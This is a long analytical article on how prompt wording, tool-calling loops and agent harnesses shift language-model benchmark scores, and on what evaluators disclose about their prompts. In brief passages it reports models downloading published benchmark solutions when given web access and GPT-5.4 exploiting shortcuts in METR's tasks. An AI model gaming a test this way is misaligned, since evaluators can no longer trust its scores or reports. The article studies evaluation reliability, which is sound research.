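| Molecules | 504, multiple choice | The answer |
| Graphs (networks of nodes and edges) | 504, multiple choice | The answer |
| Music notation | 361, multiple choice | Usually the right number of bars; often the wrong key or time signature |
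| Financial tables | 500, numerical | Rows, columns and calculations |
| Mathematics | 336, numerical | Calculations and solutions to equations |

Giving a model tools would change several things at once, including how the grader reads the answer, whether the model can reason before answering and what information it has. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore ran the same questions and wordings under a series of matched conditions.

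| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| First-token read | The grader takes whichever option letter is most probable as the first token of the reply |
| Fixed readout | The prompt ends with "ANSWER:", and the grader reads the letter there |
| Reasoning | The model writes freely before the answer line |
| Supplied report | The prompt already contains the tool's result, and there is nothing to call |
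| Tools | The model may make up to six calls in a plain-text loop before it answers |
| Constant tools | The loop is the same, but every tool replies "no information" |

In the two numerical domains, the model writes a number on the answer line, and there is no first-token or supplied-report condition.

Switching from the first-token read to the fixed readout directly tests Hua and colleagues' objection. The switch made 36 of 45 model comparisons on graphs less sensitive to wording, but changed very little on molecules and music. For agents, the difference between tools and the supplied report matters more than the choice of readout. Both give access to the same information, but only the tools condition requires the model to call tools to get it.

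### Wording spread and call frequency

For models A and B, let D(w) be A's accuracy minus B's under wording w. The wording spread is the range of this difference over the set of wordings:

S = max D(w) − min D(w)

A wording that raises or lowers both models' scores equally does not change D, so it adds nothing to the spread. D can also vary without a reversal, since A could lead by 2 points under one wording and by 20 under another.

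Accuracy under one wording also depends on how often the model calls a tool. Let c be its call frequency, a₁ its accuracy in episodes with a call, and a₀ its accuracy in episodes without one. Then

acc = c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀ = a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀)

This is true by definition and implies nothing about causes. A model may call the tool mainly on questions that are hard for it, in which case a₁ − a₀ does not measure the benefit of a call.

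Suppose both models are right 98% of the time when they call a tool and 45% of the time when they don't, so a₁ − a₀ is 0.53. Only model A is sensitive to the prompt wording.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's call frequency | 95% | 60% |
| A's accuracy | 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.53 = 0.954 | 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.768 |
| B's call frequency | 85% | 85% |
| B's accuracy | 0.45 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.901 | 0.901 |
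| A minus B | +0.053 | −0.133 |

Model A wins by 5 points under wording 1 and loses by 13 under wording 2, so the wording spread is about 0.19. Neither model has become better or worse at using the tool's result, and both would score 98% if given that result. The spread shrinks if the tool is less useful. With an a₁ of 0.60, the same change in how often A calls the tool would produce a spread of about 0.05.

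### What happened when the models had tools

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted in advance that tools would halve each pair's spread across prompt wordings, because a program returns the same result however the prompt is worded. Many spreads grew instead. For molecules, the median spread was 0.17 with the text loop and 0.02 with the report supplied.

The next table compares tool use with reasoning alone. Each comparison covers one pair of models on one written form of the questions (for example, a molecule can appear as a chemical name or a string of symbols). The last column shows the estimated share of the change in accuracy differences that is associated with changes in how often the models call tools.

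| Domain | Comparisons | Wider spread with tools | Narrower | Median change in spread | Share linked to call frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 60 | 37 | 2 | +0.12 | 94% |
| Graphs | 45 | 12 | 0 | +0.03 | 75% |
| Music | 45 | 17 | 0 | +0.06 | 57% |
| Tables | 45 | 15 | 0 | +0.08 | 6% |
| Mathematics | 15 | 5 | 0 | +0.04 | 7% |

A few models cause much of this. Every wider comparison on graphs includes Llama 3.1 8B, and every one in mathematics includes Qwen3-30B-A3B.

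Modrzejewski and Radzikowski count a reversal only if each model in a pair leads the other by more than five points under at least one wording. When models used tools, 4 of the 15 pairs reversed in molecules, 4 in music and 2 in mathematics. No pairs reversed in any domain with the fixed readout or with reasoning alone. Varlamov and colleagues found similar reversals between wordings.

With tools, ranking a pair of models under a single wording gave the same order as the five-wording average 85% of the time in molecules and 76% in music, compared with about 90% under the fixed readout. Someone who picked the top model under one wording and then used it with the other four wordings would lose about three points of accuracy in music and less than one elsewhere, a modest loss on average. Ranking errors matter more to someone comparing two particular models.

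Phi-4's results in molecules show how misleading such a comparison can be. With tools it scored 75%, the lowest of the six models and 17 points behind the next one. With the report supplied it scored 98%, within two points of the best. It called a tool in only half its episodes. If it was right 98% of the time after a call, the identity implies 52% accuracy without one, which is also its score under the fixed readout. Its last place therefore reflects how rarely it used the tool, which is a real weakness in an agent but a different one from being bad at chemistry or unable to read a tool's output.

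Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced about a quarter of the supplied reports with wrong ones to test whether results with the supplied report look stable only because every model scores close to 100%. Accuracy fell by up to 26 points, but none of the 105 comparisons became more sensitive to wording than under the fixed readout. In molecules, the models lost almost exactly as much accuracy as they would have lost by copying the wrong reports. They seem to copy the report under any wording, so the instability must come from the steps needed to obtain the report.

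The effect also appears with new prompts, but its size depends partly on the wordings chosen and is less certain for other prompts. On five new wordings alone, two of the three model pairs reversed order for molecules with tools, and none did under the fixed readout. With ten wordings instead of five, the typical range for molecules nearly tripled with tools for the three models tested and grew by 12% under the fixed readout, though a range can only grow as an evaluator adds wordings. When the statistical analysis also treats the wordings as a random sample, only 6 of the 37 wider molecule comparisons remain clearly wider.

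### The instruction to give only the answer

The wordings for the multiple-choice domains all ask for a letter, in forms such as "Give the letter" and "Respond with only the option letter". The second lowers call frequencies most. It comes just after the tool description, so the model gets instructions for writing a call and then an instruction to write only a letter.

Qwen2.5-72B, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested in addition to their six main models, seems to have taken this literally. On molecules, it called a tool in at most 3% of episodes under that wording and in at least 61% under each of the others. When every wording ended with the same neutral sentence, it called a tool every time. On graphs, the same change cut the gap between Llama 3.1 8B's highest and lowest call rates from 69 percentage points to 9.

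The evaluator has written a prompt that contradicts itself, and a model that answers "B" has followed its last instruction, so it seems harsh to call the model inconsistent. Evaluators can easily make this mistake when they add tools to an older multiple-choice benchmark, whose prompts ask for a bare letter to keep grading simple.

The clause explains only part of the range in call frequency. Without it, the range in molecules fell from 43 points to 35 for Qwen3-8B and from 27 to 21 for Phi-4. When the wordings were ranked by call frequency for each of the six models, the rankings barely agreed (Kendall's W was at most 0.13), so an evaluator could not have fixed the problem by finding one neutral prompt.

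### Getting models to call consistently

Several other changes to the molecule test kept the questions and wordings the same. The table gives the range of each model's call frequency across the five wordings, in percentage points, and the number of comparisons with a wider spread than under the fixed readout.

| Change to the text loop | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Wider comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
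| None | 43 | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Same final sentence in every wording | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Refuse the first answer given without a call | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 of 12 |
| Second tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 12 |
| Third tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
| Half of the tool results wrong | 42 | 25 | 23 | 0 of 12 |

With the second description, all three models called a tool in at least 94% of episodes, and the extra sensitivity disappeared. With the third, the sensitivity hardly changed. An evaluator's conclusion about how much wording matters here would therefore have depended on which description they happened to write.

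The last row is a good check on the explanation because wrong results left the call frequencies almost unchanged but made calls less useful. The spreads shrank, as the identity predicts. A stable comparison is not necessarily a good one, however, since nobody would want a tool that is wrong half the time.

Moving the description into the system prompt made Qwen3-8B call a tool in every molecule episode and widened the range of Llama 3.1 8B's call frequency from 22 points to 52.

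Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ran three models with native function calling. The table shows the range of each model's call frequency across wordings, in points, first for the text loop and then for native function calling.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 43 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 26 → 0 |
| Graphs | 10 → 1 | 69 → 1 | 6 → 7 |
| Music | 34 → 10 | 48 → 1 | 24 → 23 |
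| Tables | 36 → 1 | 45 → 0 | 29 → 63 |
| Mathematics | 9 → 60 | 6 → 0 | 10 → 12 |

Native calling solved the problem in molecules, where all three models called a tool every time and no comparison was still wider than under the fixed readout. On graphs, the number of wider comparisons fell from four of nine to one. Native calling also made Llama's call frequency almost constant across wordings in every domain. But Mistral's call frequency in tables came to depend much more on the wording, as did Qwen3-8B's in mathematics, which ranged from 24% to 84% across wordings.

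These results come from open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and mostly a call syntax invented for the study. Size alone does not predict which models are sensitive to wording. Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called tools under almost every wording, but Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous generation, had the widest range across wordings of any model tested.

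Reasoning may also change how often a model calls tools. Qwen3-8B called a tool in 84% of molecule episodes with its thinking mode off and in 12% with it on, because it usually tried to work out the answer itself when thinking was on. The study includes no current flagship models, which might call tools far more reliably. But formally worded requests made one of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, skip its tools more often in Chen and colleagues' email tests.

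### When the tool returns only part of the answer

In tables and mathematics, a tool returns a value that the model still has to use correctly. Call frequency accounts for less than a tenth of the movement between models there, although tools still widened a third of the comparisons. A model can call a tool equally often under two wordings but look up a different row, pass different arguments or misuse the result, and c does not measure these differences.

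The loop itself also caused problems. In tables, tools that always replied "no information" widened the gap in 32 of 45 comparisons, more than twice as many as working tools did. Four of the models kept calling the empty tools until they hit the six-call limit in 17% to 68% of episodes. Even working tools lowered most models' accuracy in these two domains. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56% in mathematics when it reasoned without tools and 30% with them.

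Another test on graphs suggests that the type of tool matters more than the subject. Three models were given only tools that list a node's neighbors or check whether two nodes share an edge, so they had to combine several results to reach most answers. Llama's accuracy fell from 83% with the full set of tools to 61%, slightly below its score with no tools. Missing a call has little effect on accuracy when the call would not have settled the question, and the number of comparisons with a wider spread than under the fixed readout fell from four to none.

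Most agent tasks resemble table and mathematics tasks more than molecule tasks. In the lamp exchange, the catalogue lookup returned twelve lamps, and the model still had to choose one. An agent also can't guess an order number, so it has less reason to skip the lookup than a model answering a question with four options. For such tasks, a steady call frequency is weak evidence that the models will rank in the same order after the prompt is reworded, so the evaluator has to reword it and compare task success.

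## What swapping the whole harness shows

Few tests of the strongest current models change only the prompt. In 2026, several research groups instead swapped the whole harness and reran the same tasks with the same model. Most of them used coding agents, which edit a software repository and pass a task if the edited code passes its tests.

A swap like this changes the system prompt, the tools, the handling of long conversations and the stopping rules all at once. Let s(P, R) be a model's success rate with system prompt P and the rest of the harness R. Moving from harness A to harness B changes the score by

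s(P_B, R_B) − s(P_A, R_A) = [s(P_B, R_A) − s(P_A, R_A)] + [s(P_B, R_B) − s(P_B, R_A)]

The first bracket is the effect of B's prompt in harness A, and the second is the effect of everything else. The experiment measures only their sum. A small sum could mean that both effects are small, or that they are large but cancel out. A small sum therefore limits how large the effect of the whole package can be, but not the effect of the prompt alone.

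*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) reports a large effect that swapping the whole harness would miss. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50.4% of a set of repository tasks in a harness with a structural index of the code, and 41.9% in the same harness with the index switched off. In OpenCode, a different harness, it solved 45.3%. That is 5.1 points below the score with the index and 3.4 points above the score without it, so comparing OpenCode with either version alone would not show that the index adds 8.5 points.

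### Production harnesses compared with reruns

The most careful harness swap is a Shandong University study, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. The first version, which the press covered, tested five models. The harnesses differ greatly in how much text they send with every request.

| Harness | Tools | System prompt and tool definitions | When the conversation gets long |
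|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell and file tools | 16,600 tokens | Shortens it |
| OpenCode | Shell, file and search tools | 7,000 tokens | Shortens it |
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell only | 800 tokens | Keeps it all; the run ends if it no longer fits |

All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, and four of them also attempted the other 447. Liu and Han repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, to compare the effect of changing the harness with ordinary variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on this benchmark vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, somewhat like the seed effects on BFCL.

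On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over the four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). For each model, the interval excluded a difference of more than five points. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same harness, while changing the model altered 26%.

OpenCode did worse than the other two harnesses with some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed them by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Testing only one of these models would therefore have misled an evaluator about how well OpenCode works with the other.

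Part of OpenCode's deficit with Qwen probably comes from a limit on reply length. When the model hit the limit partway through a reply, Claude Code sent a message telling it to continue, and OpenCode did not. OpenCode stopped at that point in 34 runs, 33 of which failed. Liu and Han then took 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed, either after a cut-off reply or without editing any code, and retried them with and without Claude Code's exact continuation message. The success rate was 63.4% with the message and 58.5% without it, a difference well within chance. The 58.5% is surprising because the unmodified harness had failed all of these tasks the first time.

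The same study also shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Across both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

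Costs differed more than scores did, though not for every model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, but with Claude Opus 5.5 it cost only 8% more. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more than Claude Code despite its shorter prompt, because it took 141 steps per task to Claude Code's 104.

The result for Opus 5.5 is less informative than it looks because the model solved between 93% and 95% of the larger set in every harness, which left little room for a better harness to help. OpenAI has also concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer gives a meaningful signal, partly because of contamination, and a model that has memorized a fix needs less help from its harness. Liu and Han did stop models from looking up the fixes. In early runs with web access, models had downloaded the published solution in 71% of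 the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

A harder benchmark gives a similar picture. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has results for three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness explains 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeds, and the model explains 2.7%. Such percentages make both effects sound negligible. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is at most 0.25, so they correspond to standard deviations of at most

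√(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7 points between harnesses

√(0.027 × 0.25) ≈ 8.2 points between models

### Two smaller studies

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was close to statistical significance. That gap would be 10 points based on their table of failure types, which lists slightly fewer successes than their main results.

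We can learn very little about prompts from these gaps, because Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt. The prompts differed only in some vocabulary and a short paragraph on using the tools. The harnesses still differed in their tools, preloaded context, retry logic and stopping rules (OpenCode had no limit on turns).

They also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is hard to believe, because Goose's figures work out to 13,000 to 14,000 tokens per attempt, or well under 1,000 per turn, which is too few for a system prompt and a growing conversation. Goose's counter probably recorded only part of the traffic. Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting may have contributed to the gap.

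*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) uses 80 private tasks to compare each company's own harness with deepagents, which works with models from any provider. Token counts are easy to get wrong across harnesses, and Arjmandi had to withdraw the cost results in the first version of the study because his software had counted cached input twice for one harness. The table gives success rates in percent.

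| Tasks | Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness | Opus 4.8, deepagents | GPT-5.5, OpenAI's harness | GPT-5.5, deepagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 repository tasks | 37.7 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| 19 contest problems | 84.2 | 60.5 | 100 | 100 |
| All 80 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 54.4 |

Each model's overall score differed by 1.25 points between the harnesses, but in opposite directions. The 95% intervals are wide, from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. They include differences that a developer would care about, so the study doesn't show that the harnesses are equivalent.

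Opus scored nearly the same overall in both harnesses, but in Anthropic's it scored 9 points lower on repository tasks and 24 points higher on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test. If the pattern is real, the overall difference between the harnesses depends mainly on the mix of tasks. With equal numbers of each kind, Anthropic's harness would have led by about seven points.

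Stopping rules may also have affected the comparison. Opus reached the 20-minute time limit in 32 of its 160 runs with deepagents, but in only one with Anthropic's harness. In 11 of those 32 runs, the code already passed the tests when time ran out. With more time, some of the other 21 might have passed too.

### Where the large gaps come from

The effects are far larger on other benchmarks. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests general-purpose agents on 350 software repairs, changing the harness moved the success rate by 27.4 points, almost as much as the 29.4 points from changing the model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers broader office and software workflows, and its earlier, 106-task version had a 23.8-point spread between six harnesses.

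Chance can't account for gaps as large as 27 points. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues imply that a score on 350 tasks has a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points. With that much variation, the best and worst scores of five equally good harnesses would differ by about 4 points on average. Chance variation between single runs may therefore explain many of the gaps of a few points in this literature.

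A poor connection between harness and benchmark can affect scores more than the choice of harness. *Claw-SWE-Bench* uses an adapter, a layer of software that gives the agent access to the repository and passes its work to the grader. With the same model, GLM 5.1, the harness OpenClaw scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, according to the paper's abstract. That 54-point difference is twice the spread between harnesses, and it comes from the adapter, which is part of neither the model nor the harness. An overly strict parser has a similar effect. The benchmark compares harnesses through a shared adapter protocol, but some harnesses may still fit that protocol better than others.

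Liu and Han had a milder version of this problem. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use and can't do so without a network, so they installed the program in advance. Without the program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hardest tasks, though 45 tasks are too few to be confident of that figure.

Model strength probably matters too. Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, attributes the 27.4-point spread to Qwen 3.6-flash, a lightweight model. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), more complex harnesses tend to add less over mini-SWE-agent as models get stronger. The weakest models may also gain little because they can't use the extra features. But strength can't be the whole explanation. On the larger set in Liu and Han's study, scores for the modest Qwen3.6-35B-A3B varied by less than five points. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), scores for the much stronger Claude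 Opus 5 ranged from 58% to 69% across five harnesses on TUA-Bench.

Some tasks also depend more on the harness than others. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), one researcher changed only how a harness managed its context, and the number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the context window was tight. Arjmandi adds that the same change did almost nothing when the window was wide. Harness-Bench's tasks require agents to navigate files, records and local services, which may produce larger differences between harnesses than a repair in a single repository does. Its 23.8-point difference is also on a graded score, as Dickson (2026) notes in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, so it isn't directly comparable with differences in success rates.

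### Hardware as a yardstick

Computing resources alone can move a score by several points. In February 2026, Anthropic measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks such as installing software and running tests. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference between the setups with the most and the least resources (p < 0.01). gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points.

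By that standard, several of the differences above are too small to interpret. In Arjmandi's GPT-5.5 comparison, for example, OpenAI's harness ran with half as much memory as deepagents, so a 1.25-point difference doesn't show which harness is better. The 54-point adapter effect is large enough to interpret. Benchmark designers can also reduce the problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets each task's time, processor and memory allowance by Anthropic's method, and it has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

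On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 scores 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. GPT-6 Astra leads with 87.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. Its 3.6-point lead over Fable 5 in Claude Code is about the same as the 3.3-point difference between Fable 5's own two scores, so the leaderboard can't show how much of the lead comes from the model rather than the harness.

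### What this implies for strong models

Swapping one well-built coding harness for another probably changes a strong model's score by a few points on average. That is enough to reverse the order of two close models but not to reorder a field. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in all three harness settings on AI research tasks. The Opus 5 results on TUA-Bench and Arjmandi's contest problems suggest that some individual effects may be larger.

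Claude Code sends about twenty times as much prompt and tool text as mini-SWE-agent and scores about the same, which suggests that a long prompt is unnecessary for repairing code. Prompts may still matter for such models, though. Specialists wrote and tuned all of these prompts, so the comparison doesn't show what a careless or contradictory prompt would do, and an ordinary benchmark may well have one. Coding tasks also contain most of the information needed to solve them, unlike τ-bench's airline tasks, which depend on the policy in the prompt.

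Anthropic has changed the prompt alone inside Claude Code, with mixed results. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic moved some of that text into separate guides, which the model can still open when needed.

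A much smaller edit did cause harm. In April 2026 Anthropic added a prompt instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final replies under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and tested the models more widely. On one of the wider tests, the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each fell by 3%. A finding of "no measurable loss" therefore depends on which evaluations were run.

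### An experiment that would isolate the prompt

To find the prompt's share, researchers could exchange the prompts of two harnesses and leave everything else in place. This gives four combinations. Suppose a model had these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Rest of harness A | Rest of harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 60% | 54% |
| Prompt B | 66% | 61% |

An ordinary swap changes the score only from 60% to 61%. In the full table, prompt B adds 6 points in harness A and 7 in harness B, while the rest of harness B lowers the score by 5 or 6. If prompt B raised the score in one harness and lowered it in the other, no single number could describe its effect.

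The main practical difficulty is that a prompt often names its harness's tools. An instruction to use a file editor is useless in mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell. The researchers would have to keep each harness's tool instructions and swap the rest, as Vats and Golev did when they left one paragraph specific to each harness. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, changing only the tools while keeping the model, harness and prompts fixed. The interface comparisons that hold the tasks fixed have a similar aim, but they usually change the prompt and the parser together.

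A comparison of the two prompts would also need the same hardware, time limits and adapter for both, and many repeated runs. Liu and Han calculate that one run per harness on about 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time. The number of attempts needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 3,000 attempts with each prompt, or six to seven runs of the same 445 tasks.

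## What evaluators should report about their prompts

Evaluators comparing two models can give both the same prompt or tune a separate prompt for each. These methods measure different things, so a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluators state which one they used.

### One prompt for all models, or one for each

When every model gets the same prompt, any difference in scores comes from how the models respond to it. Other people can repeat the test easily, and the evaluator cannot favor a model by working harder on its prompt. A shared prompt also suits a developer who already has a prompt and wants to know whether to change models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes such a policy, in which every model gets clear instructions without worked examples, but the sampling temperature still depends on whether the model reasons and on what its developer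 recommends.

But a shared prompt may suit one model better than another. Liu and colleagues' edit to BFCL's default prompt raised Qwen3-4B's score by 14.5 points, perhaps because the edited prompt's call layout matched the model's own. Evaluators also have no agreed standard prompt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows that popular evaluation libraries use different templates for the same multiple-choice benchmark.

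The argument for tuning is that developers will adapt the prompt to the model they adopt, so a tuned score is closer to what they will get. But the score then depends on how hard the evaluator tried. Picking the best of several prompts also inflates the score by chance, as does reporting the better of two calling modes. If ten prompts are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will look about 3 points better than it is. To prevent this, the evaluator can try the same number of prompts on each model, choose between them on separate tasks, and run only the chosen prompts on the test.

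The choice of harness raises the same problem, and it greatly affected scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives percentage scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long conversations.

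| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with its reasoning retained and its history summarized. It recommends these settings for comparing models because they match those in ChatGPT and Codex.

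That is good advice for someone choosing a model to use in Codex. But the settings are part of OpenAI's interface, so a comparison across companies would need equivalent settings for each one, and every company would want a say in its own setup. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage with the plain harness. It now publishes both results with labels, which seems the best policy for evaluators who can afford to run both.

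Safety evaluations need a different policy because a low score may be a reason to release a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation (failing to bring out an ability the model has) "a measurement failure". In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit. In such cases, OpenAI advises evaluators to call the score a lower bound.

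METR (2024), an evaluation group, earlier proposed a way to direct the tuning effort. The evaluator starts with a basic setup, looks at the remaining failures, and treats those that more work could easily fix, such as malformed tool calls, differently from the rest. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it made the proposal.

Trying harder can also inflate a score. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded runs in which the model had exploited shortcuts.

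| Question | Prompt policy | What the score cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does better with the same instructions? | One shared prompt, or a set fixed in advance | What either model could do with a prompt written for it |
| Which model does better after tuning? | The same number of candidates for each model, chosen on separate tasks | What more tuning would add |
| Could this model do something dangerous? | The strongest setup within a stated budget | That the ability is absent, if the score was still rising |

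### What the companies disclose

Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) is fairly specific about harnesses and less so about prompts. It covers these tool-use benchmarks, among others:

| Benchmark | Harness or source of Gemini's score | Runs and limits given |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Google's own runs in Terminus 2 | None specific to this benchmark |
| SWE-Bench Pro | An "internal version" of Google's Antigravity harness | Average of 5 runs |
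| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | The benchmark's own environment, with special function declarations | Average of 5 runs, 100 steps |
| The Tool Decathlon | Run by the benchmark's authors | None |

Google provides no system prompt or tool descriptions for any of them. Outsiders also cannot rerun the SWE-Bench Pro test exactly, because the harness is internal. By default, scores for rival models come from their developers' own reports.

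OpenAI's playbook asks outside evaluators to publish the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards, budget and elicitation methods. The list doesn't mention the system prompt, which OpenAI includes only in its definition of a harness, so an evaluator could name the harness and leave out the prompt's wording. OpenAI disclosed more than this in 2025, when it published the full prompt behind GPT-4.1's best score on SWE-bench Verified.

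OpenAI's publicity for GPT-6 Astra was less careful. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, while ARC Prize published both scores the same day. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an ARC Prize official saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The quotation omits that this figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness.

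Anthropic disclosed a prompt addition well in its 2025 test of the "think" tool by giving separate τ-bench scores with and without the optimized prompt. Its reports on dangerous capabilities were vaguer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven companies, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models have "various tools and agentic harnesses" in automated biology tests.

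The same comparison found that Anthropic reported pass@30 on hacking challenges and OpenAI pass@12. These numbers are not comparable, because a model that solves a challenge on 5% of independent attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the institute found no mention of tools or repeated attempts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) does have a section on elicitation.

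Launch tables often combine results from several setups. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September. Companies had copied many of their rivals' scores from leaderboards or from each other. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%, while Meta's lists them at 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus leads by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. Marie reasonably attributes gaps this large between tables to differences in setup, but the published information isn't enough to identify which differences caused them.

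Some leaderboards helpfully list the harness next to each model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, Opus 5 scores 30.0% in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 22.4% in Codex. Each score is for a model and its harness together, and Vats and Golev recommend treating that pair as the unit of evaluation.

The model named in a report may not have answered every test prompt. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safety classifiers kept some test prompts from reaching Claude Fable 5. In Claude Code, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and the harness recorded the switch in a separate log event. An evaluator who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

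### The demonstrations that contained the test

Evaluators should also publish the worked examples in their prompts, as a case from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) shows. In December 2025, HAL's maintainers removed an agent from the *TAU-bench Airline* page because of leaked test tasks. The agent was listed as "few-shot", meaning that its prompt included demonstrations of solved tasks.

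A model given demonstrations from the test can copy a solution instead of working it out from the airline's policy. With only 50 airline tasks, each leaked task can add up to two percentage points to the score. Readers could not have detected the leak from the label "few-shot", but anyone with the demonstration file could have searched it for the customers and reservations that appear in the test.

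A text search will not catch every leak, because a developer might read the failed test runs and then write a rule that fixes those failures without copying any text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompt mentioned hidden tests, and one of the notes in Zhang and colleagues' geochemistry experiment more or less described the trap in the questions. Evaluators should therefore also disclose which tasks they looked at while writing the prompt.

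### What to publish

Chemical and biological safety tests already have a reporting standard, STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with that standard. For tool use, an evaluator should publish at least the following.

- The exact system prompt and tool descriptions. A summary can leave out the sentence that matters, such as the instruction to give only the option letter, which nearly stopped Qwen2.5-72B from calling its tools. The prompts for any simulated user or judge belong here too. Liu and colleagues had to tell their simulated user, "You must respond as a USER, not as an assistant", because it sometimes slipped into the agent's role.
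- Any demonstrations, their order and their source. HAL's case explains the source. The order matters because Yao and colleagues' ReAct scores on ALFWorld ranged from 48% to 71% with different ordered pairs of examples.
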